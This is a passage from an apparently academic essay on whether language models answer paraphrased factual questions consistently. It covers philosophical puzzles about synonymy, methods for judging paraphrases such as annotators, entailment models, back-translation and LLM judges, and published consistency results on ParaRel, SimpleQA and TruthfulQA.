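|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *Frankenstein*? / Who is the author of *Frankenstein*? | Nearly | Nearly | Yes | Yes |
| What is the capital of the Netherlands? / What is the seat of government of the Netherlands? | No | No | No | For some users |
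| Where was Mary Shelley born? / Where was the author of *Frankenstein* born? | No | No | Yes | Usually |
| In which year did Marie Curie win her Nobel Prize? / In which years did Marie Curie win Nobel Prizes? | No | No | Strictly, no | Usually |
| In what year did the Berlin Wall fall? / On what date did the Berlin Wall fall? | No | One way only | No | Sometimes |

"Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" and "Who is the author of *Frankenstein*?" have the same answer, Mary Shelley. But the same rewording can change the answer for other books. If a ghostwriter produced a celebrity's memoir, "Who wrote it?" may call for the ghostwriter's name and "Who is the author?" for the name on the cover. A researcher who applies one rewording to thousands of titles therefore can't assume that it always preserves the question's meaning.

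In most countries, "capital" and "seat of government" refer to the same city. In the Netherlands, the capital is Amsterdam but the government sits in The Hague. A model that gives these two answers is correct, while one that answers "Amsterdam" to both questions is consistent but wrong about the seat of government. The two questions mean the same only by the standard of intent, and only for a user who thinks that a capital is by definition where the government sits.

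The questions about Mary Shelley's birthplace have the same correct answer, London, but the one that describes her as the author of *Frankenstein* also requires the model to know who wrote the novel. Someone else might have written it, so neither question entails the other. If the model gets only the *Frankenstein* version wrong, it may still know where Mary Shelley was born.

The two questions about Marie Curie differ in *presupposition*. A question presupposes whatever must be true for it to have a true answer, according to the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel. Asking in which year Curie won "her Nobel Prize" presupposes that she won exactly one. She won two, in 1903 and 1911, so strictly the question has no true answer, and the best response is to correct it. A model that answers "1903" here but gives both years when the question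 is in the plural has failed to correct a false presupposition, which doesn't show that it is unaware of the second prize.

The two Berlin Wall questions differ in the level of detail they ask for. The full date, 9 November 1989, includes the year, but a model can get the year right and the day wrong without contradicting itself. "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" doesn't specify the level of detail, so whether "1989" is a sufficient answer depends on what the user wants.

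For testing safety relative to a question, mutual entailment seems the best starting point. Part-by-part synonymy would exclude natural rewordings such as "Which city serves as Australia's capital?", while the two looser standards would let in questions that a model could get wrong without being wrong about the original. The questions should also call for the same short answer, which excludes the pair about who will and won't go to the party. And a competent reader should be able to see that they are equivalent without working anything out, which excludes unrelated sums and the rewording based on Fermat's theorem.

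### Accepting a sentence and doubting its synonym

Even the strictest standard faces a difficulty that Gottlob Frege raised in 1892. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with the Superman stories. Lois Lane believes that Superman is strong but not that Clark Kent is, because she doesn't realise they are the same man. If a name contributes only the person it refers to, then "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" mean the same thing, and Lois seems both to believe it and not to believe it.

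Perhaps names are a special case, but in 1950 Benson Mates argued that ordinary synonyms raise the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* presents his argument using the words "lawyer" and "attorney", on the assumption that they are synonyms:

- No one doubts that whoever believes that lawyers are rich believes that lawyers are rich.
- No one doubts that whoever believes that lawyers are rich believes that attorneys are rich.

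The first sentence is true, but the second is false because some philosophers have doubted exactly this. Yet the sentences differ only in one synonym. The argument works even if those philosophers were mistaken, because it requires only that they had the doubt.

Church replied with a translation test, using "fortnight" and "a period of fourteen days". German has no single word for a fortnight, so a careful translator would translate both expressions the same way. The claim that Mates doubts one sentence but not the other then becomes a contradiction in German. Since the language we reason in should not matter, Church concluded that Mates did not really have the doubt he reported, and instead doubted something about English words, namely whether everyone who fits one English description also fits another.

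The philosopher Tyler Burge objected that anyone who understands "attorney" knows that the word applies to attorneys, so a doubt about the words leads back to a doubt about attorneys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that this step requires knowing what "attorney" means, which the doubter may not. But it says that Church never explained how someone who understands the words could doubt that they apply to the same people. Church's reply is therefore convincing when the doubter doesn't fully understand the words, but less convincing for Mates's philosophers, who did.

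Kripke (1979), in *A Puzzle About Belief*, argued that the trouble does not come from swapping names or synonyms. In his example, Pierre, who speaks only French, hears about a beautiful city called "Londres" and says "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without translating between the two languages. He never realises that "London" and "Londres" name the same city, so he says "London is not pretty" without taking back what he said in French.

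Kripke needs only two principles to create the puzzle. A normal speaker who sincerely accepts a sentence after reflection believes what it says, and a correct translation of a true sentence is also true. Together they imply that Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it is not. Even if he is a brilliant logician, he can't discover the conflict by logic alone, because he lacks information.

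The puzzle also arises within one language. Kripke's Peter hears of Paderewski the pianist and of Paderewski the politician, and wrongly assumes they are two people. Someone could also learn the words "furze" and "gorse" separately and wonder whether they name the same plant. Kripke knew of no satisfactory account of what Pierre believes, and suggested that our usual ways of attributing beliefs may break down in such cases.

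### What the replies imply for a model

Suppose a model correctly answers 106 BC when asked when Cicero was born, but answers 43 BC, the year he died, when asked when Tully was born. Tully is an old English name for Cicero. Whether the two answers contradict each other depends on how we resolve Frege's puzzle.

On Frege's own view, each name has a *sense*, a way of presenting the person it refers to. "Cicero" and "Tully" have different senses, so the two answers express beliefs in different propositions. The model is consistent but has missed the further fact that Cicero is Tully. Strictly, it has also answered two different questions, so the second answer does not make the first one unsafe.

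Kripke objects that many people could say only that Cicero was "a famous Roman orator", and would probably say the same of Tully. They associate the same thing with both names, yet they can still wonder whether the names belong to one man or two. Frege's view is also risky to apply to models. If we inferred a difference in sense whenever a model answered differently, two wordings would count as the same question only when the model gave both the same answer. That would excuse every failure, as would calling every paraphrase that changed the answer distant.

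Other philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Naive Russellians, hold that a name contributes only its bearer to what a sentence says. If so, the model has given conflicting answers about a single man, and its beliefs are inconsistent. But Naive Russellians distinguish what someone believes from the way they believe it, and hold that a person is irrational only if they believe and disbelieve a proposition in the same way. The model could therefore be inconsistent just because it failed to recognize that two sentences were about the same person. On this view, the second answer is a false answer to the original question and counts against safety. This view also leads to some strange reports of belief. For instance, if Lois believes that Superman is stronger than Clark Kent, she must also believe that Superman is stronger than Superman.

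One compromise is that both wordings express the same proposition, but a report of belief also conveys how the person thinks of it. Mark Crimmins and John Perry hold that the context of the report determines which way of thinking is relevant. "The model believes that Cicero was born in 106 BC" could then be true when we are discussing its answers to one wording and false when we are discussing its answers to the other. Whether the model knows the date might likewise depend on which wording we have in mind.

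Church pointed out that a person who speaks only German can share a belief with someone who speaks only English. A paraphrase test depends on the same idea, since it is meant to find out whether a model has one belief that it can express in answer to different wordings. A theory could do without propositions and say only that a model accepts some sentences and rejects others. A model that accepted "Cicero was born in 106 BC" and rejected "Tully was born in 106 BC" would then not contradict itself, because the sentences are different. But the theory would still have to explain what the German and English speakers share.

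Church's reply to Mates suggests another diagnosis, that the model has trouble with the word "Tully" rather than with facts about Cicero. This seems right for rare names and technical terms. Someone who has memorised that Cicero was born in 106 BC knows this even if they have never heard the name "Tully" and would guess wrongly when asked when Tully was born. It would be odd to hold models to a higher standard, so a test of safety should leave out wordings that a well-informed person might not recognise as the same question.

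Pierre holds conflicting beliefs about London because he does not know that London is Londres, and he would revise one of them if we told him. "Which city serves as Australia's capital?" is a different case, because nobody learns about "the capital of Australia" and "the city that serves as Australia's capital" separately and then wonders whether they are the same place. A model that already agrees that the two questions about Australia have the same answer, but still answers "Canberra" to one and "Sydney" to the other, is not missing a fact of this kind. Its answers look like plain inconsistency about a single proposition, unless they do not express settled beliefs at all, a possibility that a later section considers.

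## How sameness of meaning is judged: annotators, entailment models, back-translation and LLM judges

A paraphrase test can involve thousands of pairs of questions, and researchers have to decide whether the two questions in each pair mean the same thing. They can ask people, run a trained classifier, translate the questions into another language and back, or ask a language model. All of these methods make mistakes in both directions. If a method accepts two questions that differ in meaning, a model can answer both correctly and still look unreliable. If it rejects a paraphrase, the test loses a wording that might have exposed a real failure.

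### Human annotators

Researchers usually check the other procedures against human judgement, but human judgement depends heavily on the instructions. *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases* (Dolan and Brockett, 2005) describes how Microsoft Research built its paraphrase corpus from news reports. A program picked out 5,801 sentence pairs that looked like paraphrases. Two people judged each pair, and a third settled disagreements. They accepted 67 percent of the pairs.

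Dolan and Brockett considered requiring entailment in both directions, but this would have left them mostly with near-copies, such as two sentences that differ only in "however" and "but". They therefore told the judges to use their best judgement about whether two sentences, at a high level, "mean the same thing". By this looser standard, two reports that the genome of the fungus behind sudden oak death had been sequenced were paraphrases, although one named the institute that did the work and the other referred only to US scientists.

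The judges also saw tags in place of certain details, such as a day tag for "Tuesday" and a money tag for "$10,000". The researchers restored the original words only when they released the corpus, so the judges could not tell when two sentences gave different days or sums. This does little harm in a study of how journalists rephrase each other, but pairs with mismatched details would be useless for testing factual answers.

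The two judges agreed on 84 percent of the pairs. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, since two people who each accepted two-thirds of the pairs at random would still agree on 56 percent. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and here it was 0.62. The researchers tried to raise it by making the task more concrete, but agreement fell. For example, they added a checkbox for cases where one sentence fully entailed the other, which slowed the judges down and frustrated them. A different kind of concreteness can help. In *Constructing Corpora for the Development and Evaluation of Paraphrase Systems*, Cohn, Callison-Burch and Lapata defined paraphrase by which words and phrases in two sentences correspond, and found high agreement.

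The Quora question pairs are closer to what a paraphrase test needs, because people really asked these questions. Quora, a question-and-answer website, released about 400,000 pairs, each labeled as duplicates or not. A website merges duplicates when the people asking want the same information, so these labels fit a standard of same intent better than one of mutual entailment.

The Quora collection also has few pairs that share many words but differ in meaning, a gap that Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built *PAWS* to fill. Most Quora pairs with different meanings are merely related questions, and of the roughly 1,000 pairs with exactly the same words, only 20 percent differ in meaning. A classifier can therefore do well on this collection by counting shared words, without learning that word order matters.

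To create harder pairs, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that swaps words of the same type within a sentence and keeps the most natural result. It turns "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" People then corrected or rejected awkward sentences, and five annotators judged each remaining pair. Swapping words usually changed the meaning. The majority of annotators accepted 33 percent of the pairs made from Quora questions as paraphrases, and 12 percent of those made from Wikipedia sentences.

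Individual annotators agreed with the majority 92.0 percent of the time on the Quora pairs and 94.7 percent on the Wikipedia pairs. Agreement with the majority is easier to reach than agreement between two annotators, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 84 percent for the Microsoft corpus. When one annotator out of five dissents, only a fifth of the votes go against the majority, but four of the ten possible pairs of annotators disagree. Two annotators chosen at random would therefore have agreed on only 84 to 88 percent of the Quora pairs, close to the Microsoft figure.

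The researchers then dropped every pair on which fewer than four of the five annotators agreed, which removed 12 percent of the Quora pairs. One dropped pair consisted of a question about why 20th-century music was so different from 21st-century music and the same question with the centuries reversed. Three annotators thought the reversal changed the meaning. Removing such pairs makes a collection cleaner, but it also leaves published pairs that are easier to judge than those a paraphrasing program produces.

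To test factual knowledge, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, built ParaRel, a collection of sentence patterns such as "X premiered on Y" and "X originally aired on Y". They took some patterns from an earlier collection made by a program, discarded the incorrect ones, and added others from Wikipedia and from their own knowledge of English. Two more experts corrected the result, which has 328 patterns for 38 relations. Graduate students agreed with the researchers on 95.5 percent of 156 supposed paraphrases and 98.3 percent of 61 deliberately mismatched pairs, but they could reconsider any answer that conflicted with the researchers' label, which probably raised both figures.

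This careful checking of the patterns did not prevent flawed test items. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, found that ParaRel sometimes listed conflicting facts, such as both Sony and Nintendo as the producer of the SNES-CD. For the relation between a place and its official language, 280 of 900 entries were duplicates. Some patterns also became unidiomatic when a program filled them in, as in "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh", so two patterns that mean the same in general can still make a bad pair for a particular fact. Such sentences affected the measured consistency of all the models in the study.

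### Entailment models

An *entailment model* is a classifier that researchers train on pairs of sentences with human labels. Given two sentences, it estimates the probability that the first entails the second, that it contradicts the second, and that it does neither. To test for a paraphrase, researchers run it in both directions and require both scores to exceed a threshold t:

P(A entails B) > t and P(B entails A) > t

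For example, the classifier might give a score of 0.98 that "The Berlin Wall fell on 9 November 1989" entails "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989", but only 0.10 for the reverse. A test that checks only the first direction would accept this pair, while the two-way test rejects it. A one-way test can be enough for marking answers, because extra detail in a correct answer does no harm. *Revisiting NLI* (2025) uses the probability that a model's answer entails the reference answer.

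Farquhar and colleagues used the two-way test in 2024 to measure a model's uncertainty. They sampled several answers to one question and grouped those that entailed each other. In its simplest form, their measure, *semantic entropy*, is −Σ p(C) ln p(C), where p(C) is the share of answers in group C. If seven of ten answers give Canberra in various wordings and three give Sydney, the semantic entropy is 0.61. Suppose three of the Canberra answers include the detail that the city is inland. The other four don't entail this detail, so the test may split the group into four and three. This would raise the semantic entropy to 1.09, although the model's uncertainty about the capital hasn't changed.

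Entailment models can rely too much on shared words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen showed in 2019 that models of the time would typically conclude from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor. Classifiers trained to recognise paraphrases had the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues trained the early model BERT on the Quora pairs. It correctly classified more than 90 percent of other Quora pairs but only 33 percent of their word-swapped pairs. Adding about 12,000 word-swapped pairs to the training data raised accuracy on the word-swapped pairs to 85 percent. The weakness came largely from the training data, so a ready-made classifier will have weaknesses wherever its own training data had gaps.

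Names and numbers cause trouble for a similar reason. If a rewording of a long mathematics problem changes 12 to 13, or has Ben give apples to Ann instead of Ann to Ben, nearly all the words stay the same but the answer may change. Negation can make a classifier reject good paraphrases. Gururangan and colleagues found in 2018 that people writing contradictions for the standard training sets often used words such as "no" and "never", so a classifier can learn to treat these words as signs of contradiction. It might then reject "Which countries are not in the European Union?" as a paraphrase of "Which countries are outside the European Union?"

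Entailment classifiers are trained mostly on pairs of statements, so their scores on questions may not match Groenendijk and Stokhof's definition of entailment between questions. One remedy is to fill in the same answer on both sides and compare the resulting statements, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra serves as Australia's capital". The patterns in ParaRel already have this form. Raising the threshold is less reliable, because it excludes pairs with borderline scores, including some genuine paraphrases, but keeps any non-paraphrases that score high.

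### Back-translation

Back-translation is another name for round-trip translation through a second language, the *pivot*. If the translations preserve the meaning, the sentence that comes back is a paraphrase of the original. Bannard and Callison-Burch proposed a version for phrases in 2005. Two English phrases are likely to be paraphrases if they often share a translation, which they expressed as follows:

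p(e₂ | e₁) = Σ p(f | e₁) · p(e₂ | f)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the English phrases, and the sum covers all the foreign phrases f that could translate e₁. The method can fail when a foreign phrase has more than one meaning. The German word "Bank", for example, means both "bench" and "bank". If a program translates "bench" as "Bank" with probability 0.9, and "Bank" as "bank" with probability 0.6, this route alone adds 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 to the score of "bank" as a paraphrase of "bench". "Who sat on the bench?" could then come back as "Who sat on the bank?", which is fluent English but a different question.

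Even a perfect translator can't recover a distinction that the pivot language doesn't make. Finnish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so "Which prize did she win?" can return from Finnish as "Which prize did he win?" unless the context makes the person's gender clear. A human reader who saw only the returned question would not notice the error.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, turned back-translation into a score for whole sentences. They let P(x′ | x) be the probability of getting the sentence x′ by translating x into several pivot languages and back. They used Portuguese and French. Any particular long sentence has a low probability, so they compare x′ with the chance that the original returns unchanged:

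S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x))

They count x′ as equivalent to x if S is at least τ. To choose τ, they asked crowd workers which rewordings were equivalent and took the value that best separated the accepted pairs from the rejected ones, which was 0.0008. A rewording can therefore pass even if back-translation is 1,250 times less likely to produce it than to produce the original sentence. Acceptable rewordings can score this low because a sentence usually has a great many of them, and they share the probability.

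The researchers used the score to find general rules for rewording, such as replacing "What is" with "What's". They kept only rules for which at least 90 percent of the rewritten sentences scored as equivalent, and showed experts 20 rules for each of two tasks. On average, the experts accepted 17.3 rules for film reviews but only 8.7 for questions about images, so by their standard the scorer was wrong about more than half of the question rules.

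The figure for reviews is higher partly because the standard is easier to meet. One rule changes "is" to "was", which hardly matters when the task is to tell whether a reviewer liked a film. But the same change turns "Who is the prime minister?" into a different question, so a rule that experts accept for one task may be unsuitable for another.

The score worked better for making a shortlist. For the questions about images, the researchers looked for rewordings that kept the meaning but made the tested model answer wrongly. The highest-scoring rewording did both in 36 percent of comparisons, and this rose to 45 percent when people chose from the top five. The automatic rewordings also stayed closer to the original, differing by about 6 characters on average, compared with 18 for those that people wrote themselves.

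Zhang and colleagues measured how often back-translation through German changes the meaning. Their annotators rejected 1,376 of 26,897 pairs, or 5.1 percent. This probably understates the rate for paraphrase tests, because the researchers had kept only results that shared most of their words with the original, and all the sentences came from Wikipedia. They excluded the Quora questions from back-translation because their translation models handled them poorly. Newer translation systems make fewer mistakes, so both sets of results are a better guide to the kinds of error to expect than to current rates.

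### Language models as judges

An *LLM judge* is a large language model that researchers ask to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Unlike an entailment model, it can follow instructions about what should count as the same. *Hallucination-R1*, which trained a small model to write paraphrases that cause factual errors, used DeepSeek-V3 as its judge. The prompt tells the judge to identify the core question, check whether the paraphrase adds any information or changes a name, time, place or number, and then decide whether the intent is the same. The judge writes out its reasoning and ends with 1 for yes or 0 for no.

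The researchers repeated the check with two other judges, and with graduate students for 100 questions. The table shows the share of paraphrases that each accepted.

| Judge | Accepted |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83.7% |
| Graduate students, 100 questions | 83.0% |

These rates are close, but they don't show that the judges accepted the same paraphrases. Two judges with acceptance rates of 87.5 and 83 percent could disagree on almost 30 percent of the pairs if they rejected entirely different ones. To find out, we would need to compare their judgments pair by pair, which is more useful than comparing overall rates.

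DeepSeek-V3 may have been the most lenient judge because the researchers used it to train the small model, which got no reward for a paraphrase unless DeepSeek-V3 accepted it. Such training also favours altered questions that DeepSeek-V3 wrongly accepts as paraphrases. The difference from the other judges is small, so such errors cannot have been common, but they are a reason to have a different judge check the finished test set.

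Using the same model to write and approve paraphrases creates a related risk. If the model wrongly treats every country's capital as its seat of government, it may reword "What is the capital of the Netherlands?" as "What is the seat of government of the Netherlands?" It is then likely to approve the paraphrase because of the same error. An independent judge that doesn't share the error would be more likely to reject it.

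This study offers mixed evidence that models are too lenient with their own paraphrases. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 accepted 96.4 percent of its own paraphrases and 96.0 percent of those by Qwen2.5-32B, and the two sets were about equally varied. In another comparison on the same benchmark, it accepted 97.7 percent of its own and 93.2 percent of Qwen's. Since no people judged these paraphrases, the larger gap could mean either that DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own or that it wrote better ones.

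A high acceptance rate can also mean that the paraphrases stay too close to the original wording. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 98.7 percent of the paraphrases by Qwen3-8B, but these scored only 0.48 for diversity, compared with 0.88 for DeepSeek-V3's own paraphrases. Many were near-copies. A test set of near-copies would contain few errors of meaning, but it would be a weak test.

How well LLM judges match people depends on the task. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?*, a 2026 benchmark of visual reasoning, used an LLM judge to group answers by meaning. The judge's scores matched those of two experts exactly in 66 of 100 cases and came within one point in 91.

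### A filter that combines several checks

Because these procedures tend to make different mistakes, researchers can combine them. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, did this for four benchmarks, two of factual questions and two of mathematics problems:

1. The model GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, following hints such as reordering the clauses or using a formal tone.
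2. A program discarded near-copies. It counted the words that a paraphrase shared with the original, divided by the number of words in the shorter text, and kept the paraphrase only if the result was below 0.8.
3. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the two questions had the same intent and meaning, made the same assumptions and could be answered in the same way. It had to reply with only "yes" or "no".
4. An entailment model had to give a score of at least 0.75 in both directions.

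The second step removes dull paraphrases, but it also removes the cases in which classifiers that rely on shared words are most likely to go wrong. "What is the capital city of Australia?" contains all six words of "What is the capital of Australia?", so its overlap is 1 and the program discards it. The program also discards "What is the capital of Austria?", with an overlap of 0.83, and every question made purely by swapping words. "Which city serves as Australia's capital?" easily passes.

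This step protects long problems less. In a fifty-word problem, a paraphrase can replace twelve words and pass with an overlap of 0.76 while also swapping two people's names, so the later steps have to catch the swap. The rule also leaves out questions that differ by only a word or two, though people do ask them and a model might fail on them.

A collection for checking the later steps should therefore include pairs that mean the same but share few words. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) targets such pairs, while the word-swapped pairs in PAWS test whether a judge can recognize sentences that share most of their words but differ in meaning.

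Five annotators checked 1,252 of the pairs produced by Faghih and colleagues. For each pair, they judged whether the two questions "ask the exact same thing".

| Benchmark | Type of question | Pairs checked | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Factual | 232 | 98.0% |
| SimpleQA | Factual | 460 | 96.9% |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 180 | 94.6% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 380 | 92.4% |

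The lower figures for mathematics make sense because the problems are longer and a small change to one quantity can alter the answer. In a later paper, Faghih and colleagues point out that such figures measure agreement between people and the filter, not between annotators. They also say the checked pairs were ones the filter had kept. If so, about 2 to 8 percent of the kept pairs were faulty in an annotator's view, but we don't know how many genuine paraphrases the filter discarded.

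Some of the disagreements may be the annotators' mistakes. In PAWS, individual annotators disagreed with the majority on 5 to 8 percent of pairs, a rate as high as the one here. Having several people judge each pair would help separate their errors from the filter's.

The filter also risks self-approval, since GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, approved them and was one of the 13 models in the test. Faghih and colleagues examined this by requiring a second judge to agree. When they added GPT-5, agreement with people on GSM8K rose from 92.4 to about 97.7 percent, and the average number of paraphrases per question fell from 8.44 to 7.30, or about 14 percent. When they added GPT-5.4-mini instead, the number fell to 4.37, or about 48 percent. The number of paraphrases that pass the filter therefore depends heavily on the choice of judge.

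In the later paper, GPT-4.1-mini still wrote the paraphrases, but GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini judged them, so no model judged its own output. All three models come from OpenAI, however, and may miss some of the same differences in meaning.

### How a few faulty pairs affect the results

An error rate of a few percent sounds harmless, but a paraphrase test uses several wordings of each question, and one faulty wording can be enough to change the result. If a share e of the pairs is faulty and each question has k paraphrases, the chance that a question has at least one faulty paraphrase is

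1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

If 5 percent of pairs are faulty and each question has five paraphrases, the chance that a question has at least one faulty paraphrase is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. For GSM8K, if we count every disagreement with the annotators as a fault, the fault rate e was 7.6 percent. With about 8.4 paraphrases per question, 49 percent of the questions would have had at least one faulty paraphrase. With GPT-5 as a second judge, e was 2.3 percent and there were 7.3 paraphrases per question, which lowers the share to 16 percent.

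The formula assumes that faults are independent, but they probably cluster, because an ambiguous question is likely to produce several bad paraphrases. In the example with five paraphrases, the share of questions affected could range from 5 percent, if all the faults fall on the same questions, to 25 percent, if no question has more than one. The estimate of 23 percent is therefore near the top of the range.

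How much this matters depends on what the researchers count. Suppose that a perfect model answers every question correctly exactly as written, and that each faulty paraphrase has a different correct answer from the original. A program that expects the original answer will mark the model wrong on every faulty paraphrase. With five paraphrases per question and independent faults, the model gets these scores:

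| Faulty pairs | Average over all paraphrases | Right on most of the five | Right on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | Over 99.9% | 90% |
| 5% | 95% | 99.9% | 77% |
| 8% | 92% | 99.5% | 66% |

The last column corresponds to *strict accuracy*, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every tested wording. With 5 percent faulty pairs, a perfect model appears to fail on almost a quarter of the questions. *Any-wording accuracy*, the share answered correctly in at least one wording, would stay at practically 100 percent. Strict accuracy falls less in practice, because many faulty paraphrases happen to have the same answer as the original. If half of them do, the perfect model's strict accuracy is 88 percent.

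Faulty paraphrase pairs distort a test most when it has to count every failure, as a test of safety does on the strict view of Sosa and Williamson.

Faulty pairs also distort the results more for better models. Suppose that 5 percent of pairs are faulty and that half of these cause a wrong mark, which produces false failures on 2.5 percent of all pairs. If a strong model fails on 2 percent of genuine paraphrases, its genuine failures make up 1.9 percent of all pairs, so 57 percent of its apparent failures come from faulty pairs that the filter missed. For a weak model that fails on 20 percent of genuine paraphrases, the share is only 12 percent.

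The results of the stricter filter fit this pattern. Faghih and colleagues measured how often the verdict on the original wording of a GSM8K question differed from the most common verdict across its wordings. Adding GPT-5 as a second judge roughly halved this rate for GPT-4.1-mini, from 2.7 to 1.4 percent, but hardly changed it for Llama 3 8B, from 13.7 to 13.1 percent. GPT-5 may also have removed some genuine paraphrases that were hard to understand, so the removal of faulty ones may not explain all of the improvement.

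Researchers can reduce the problem without checking the whole test set by hand. A faulty pair makes a model look worse than it is only if the model seems to fail it, and a strong model seems to fail few pairs. Several people can read just those pairs, without knowing how the model answered, and discard any that differ in meaning before they count as failures. This doesn't recover valid paraphrases that the filter wrongly rejected, because nobody reads the rejected ones.

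## How factual answers change under paraphrase

When researchers reword factual questions, a model's overall score usually changes by only a few percentage points, but its answers to individual questions change much more often. Faulty paraphrases and careless grading explain some of these changes, but probably not all.

### Fill-in-the-blank tests

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues ran one of the first large tests, using ParaRel, the collection of sentence patterns that experts had corrected by hand. They tested BERT and similar models, which fill in missing words. For each fact, they put the subject into every pattern for the relation and left the object blank, as in "Homeland premiered on ___". Each relation had 8.6 patterns on average. The model could choose only from the objects listed for that relation, which made the task easier.

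The researchers defined *consistency* as the share of pattern pairs for which the model gave the same answer, right or wrong. Suppose a model answers "Showtime" for three of four patterns and "NBC" for the fourth. Four patterns make six pairs, and the answers match in three of them, so consistency for this fact is 50 percent.

The most consistent model, BERT-large, gave matching answers in 61.1 percent of pairs of paraphrases. It got 48.1 percent of facts right with the original pattern, but only 29.5 percent right with every pattern. At least one pattern produced the right answer for 65.7 percent of facts. For example, BERT-large completed "Nissan Livina Geniss is produced by" with "Nissan", but with "Renault" when "created" replaced "produced".

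A model can give consistent answers without knowing the facts. A program that always gave the most common answer for a relation would be perfectly consistent, but right 23.1 percent of the time. When the researchers trained a smaller BERT only to give matching answers, its consistency rose from 58.2 to 80.8 percent, but its accuracy fell from 45.6 to 16.9 percent.

Hagström and colleagues later removed duplicate and conflicting facts from the data, leaving 21,830 of 23,097. BERT-large's consistency on the corrected set was 60 percent, so the faulty entries had made little difference. But in 12 of the 30 remaining relations, possible answers still overlapped, as "Glasgow" and "Scotland" do. If a model gives Glasgow as a person's birthplace under one wording and Scotland under another, the scoring program counts the answers as different even though they don't contradict each other.

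The corrected data also allowed a comparison with newer models. Unlike the other models in the table, Atlas looks up passages in Wikipedia before it answers.

| Model | Right with the original pattern | Pairs with the same answer | Right with every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48% | 60% | 29% |
| LLaMA 7B | 67% | 67% | 36% |
| LLaMA 65B | 75% | 71% | 43% |
| Atlas-base | 80% | 74% | 42% |
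| Atlas-large | 81% | 77% | 47% |

Making LLaMA nine times larger raised its consistency by only four percentage points. Letting a model search Wikipedia helped more. Atlas-base, which has just 0.33 billion weights, was 74 percent consistent with search and 60 percent consistent without it. Even with search, both versions of Atlas gave the right answer in every phrasing for no more than half of the facts.

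### Stable averages and unstable answers

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models the way people usually use them, by asking whole questions and getting answers in free text. They used greedy decoding and the paraphrases that had passed their filter. Their two factual benchmarks were SimpleQA, which consists of short questions that are often hard even for strong models, and TruthfulQA, which asks about matters on which many people hold false beliefs.

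Four language models judged whether each answer was correct, incorrect or an abstention. A verdict counted only if at least three judges agreed on it, including both OpenAI models. All four judges were also among the 13 models tested.

An invented example shows how the measures work. A model answers four questions, each in its original wording and in four paraphrases.

| Question | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Paraphrase 4 | Most common verdict |
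|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| B | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| C | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| D | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Abstains | Wrong | Wrong |

- Original accuracy is the share of questions right in the original wording. Here it is 50 percent (A and B).
- Average accuracy is the share of wordings answered correctly, averaged over the questions. It is also 50 percent.
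- Majority accuracy is the share of questions whose most common verdict is "right". It is 50 percent again, but for A and C.
- The mismatch rate is the share of questions whose original verdict differs from the most common one. It is 50 percent (B and C).
- The rate of differing verdicts is the share of questions with at least two different verdicts. It is 75 percent (B, C and D).
- Strict accuracy is 25 percent (A), and any-wording accuracy is 75 percent (A, B and C).

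The model usually got B wrong after answering the original correctly, and did the reverse with C. The averages don't show these changes, because all three are 50 percent.

GPT-4.1's results on SimpleQA follow this pattern. It got 38.3 percent of questions right in the original wording and 37.4 percent on average across wordings, yet 29.7 percent of questions drew differing verdicts. Among the questions it had originally answered correctly, 11.3 percent had a different most common verdict, which lowered its score by 4.3 points. Among the questions it had missed, 7.2 percent became mostly right, which raised its score by 4.4 points. The two changes cancelled out, leaving a majority accuracy of 38.4 percent.

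The rate of differing verdicts is uncertain. Another breakdown in the paper implies about 39 percent for GPT-4.1, not 29.7 percent, and the researchers do not explain the difference. Both figures include questions that the model never got right but sometimes declined to answer. Subtracting strict accuracy from any-wording accuracy excludes these questions and gives the share that a model got right in some wordings but not all. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, that share was 24.2 percent.

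| Model | Original accuracy | Average accuracy | Differing verdicts | Strict accuracy | Any-wording accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SimpleQA* | | | | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 17.4% | 33.8% | 7.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.7% | 15.2% | 18.0% | 8.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 4.2% | 4.0% | 35.5% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| *TruthfulQA* | | | | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
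| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.6% | 68.2% | 25.3% | 48.9% | 82.0% |
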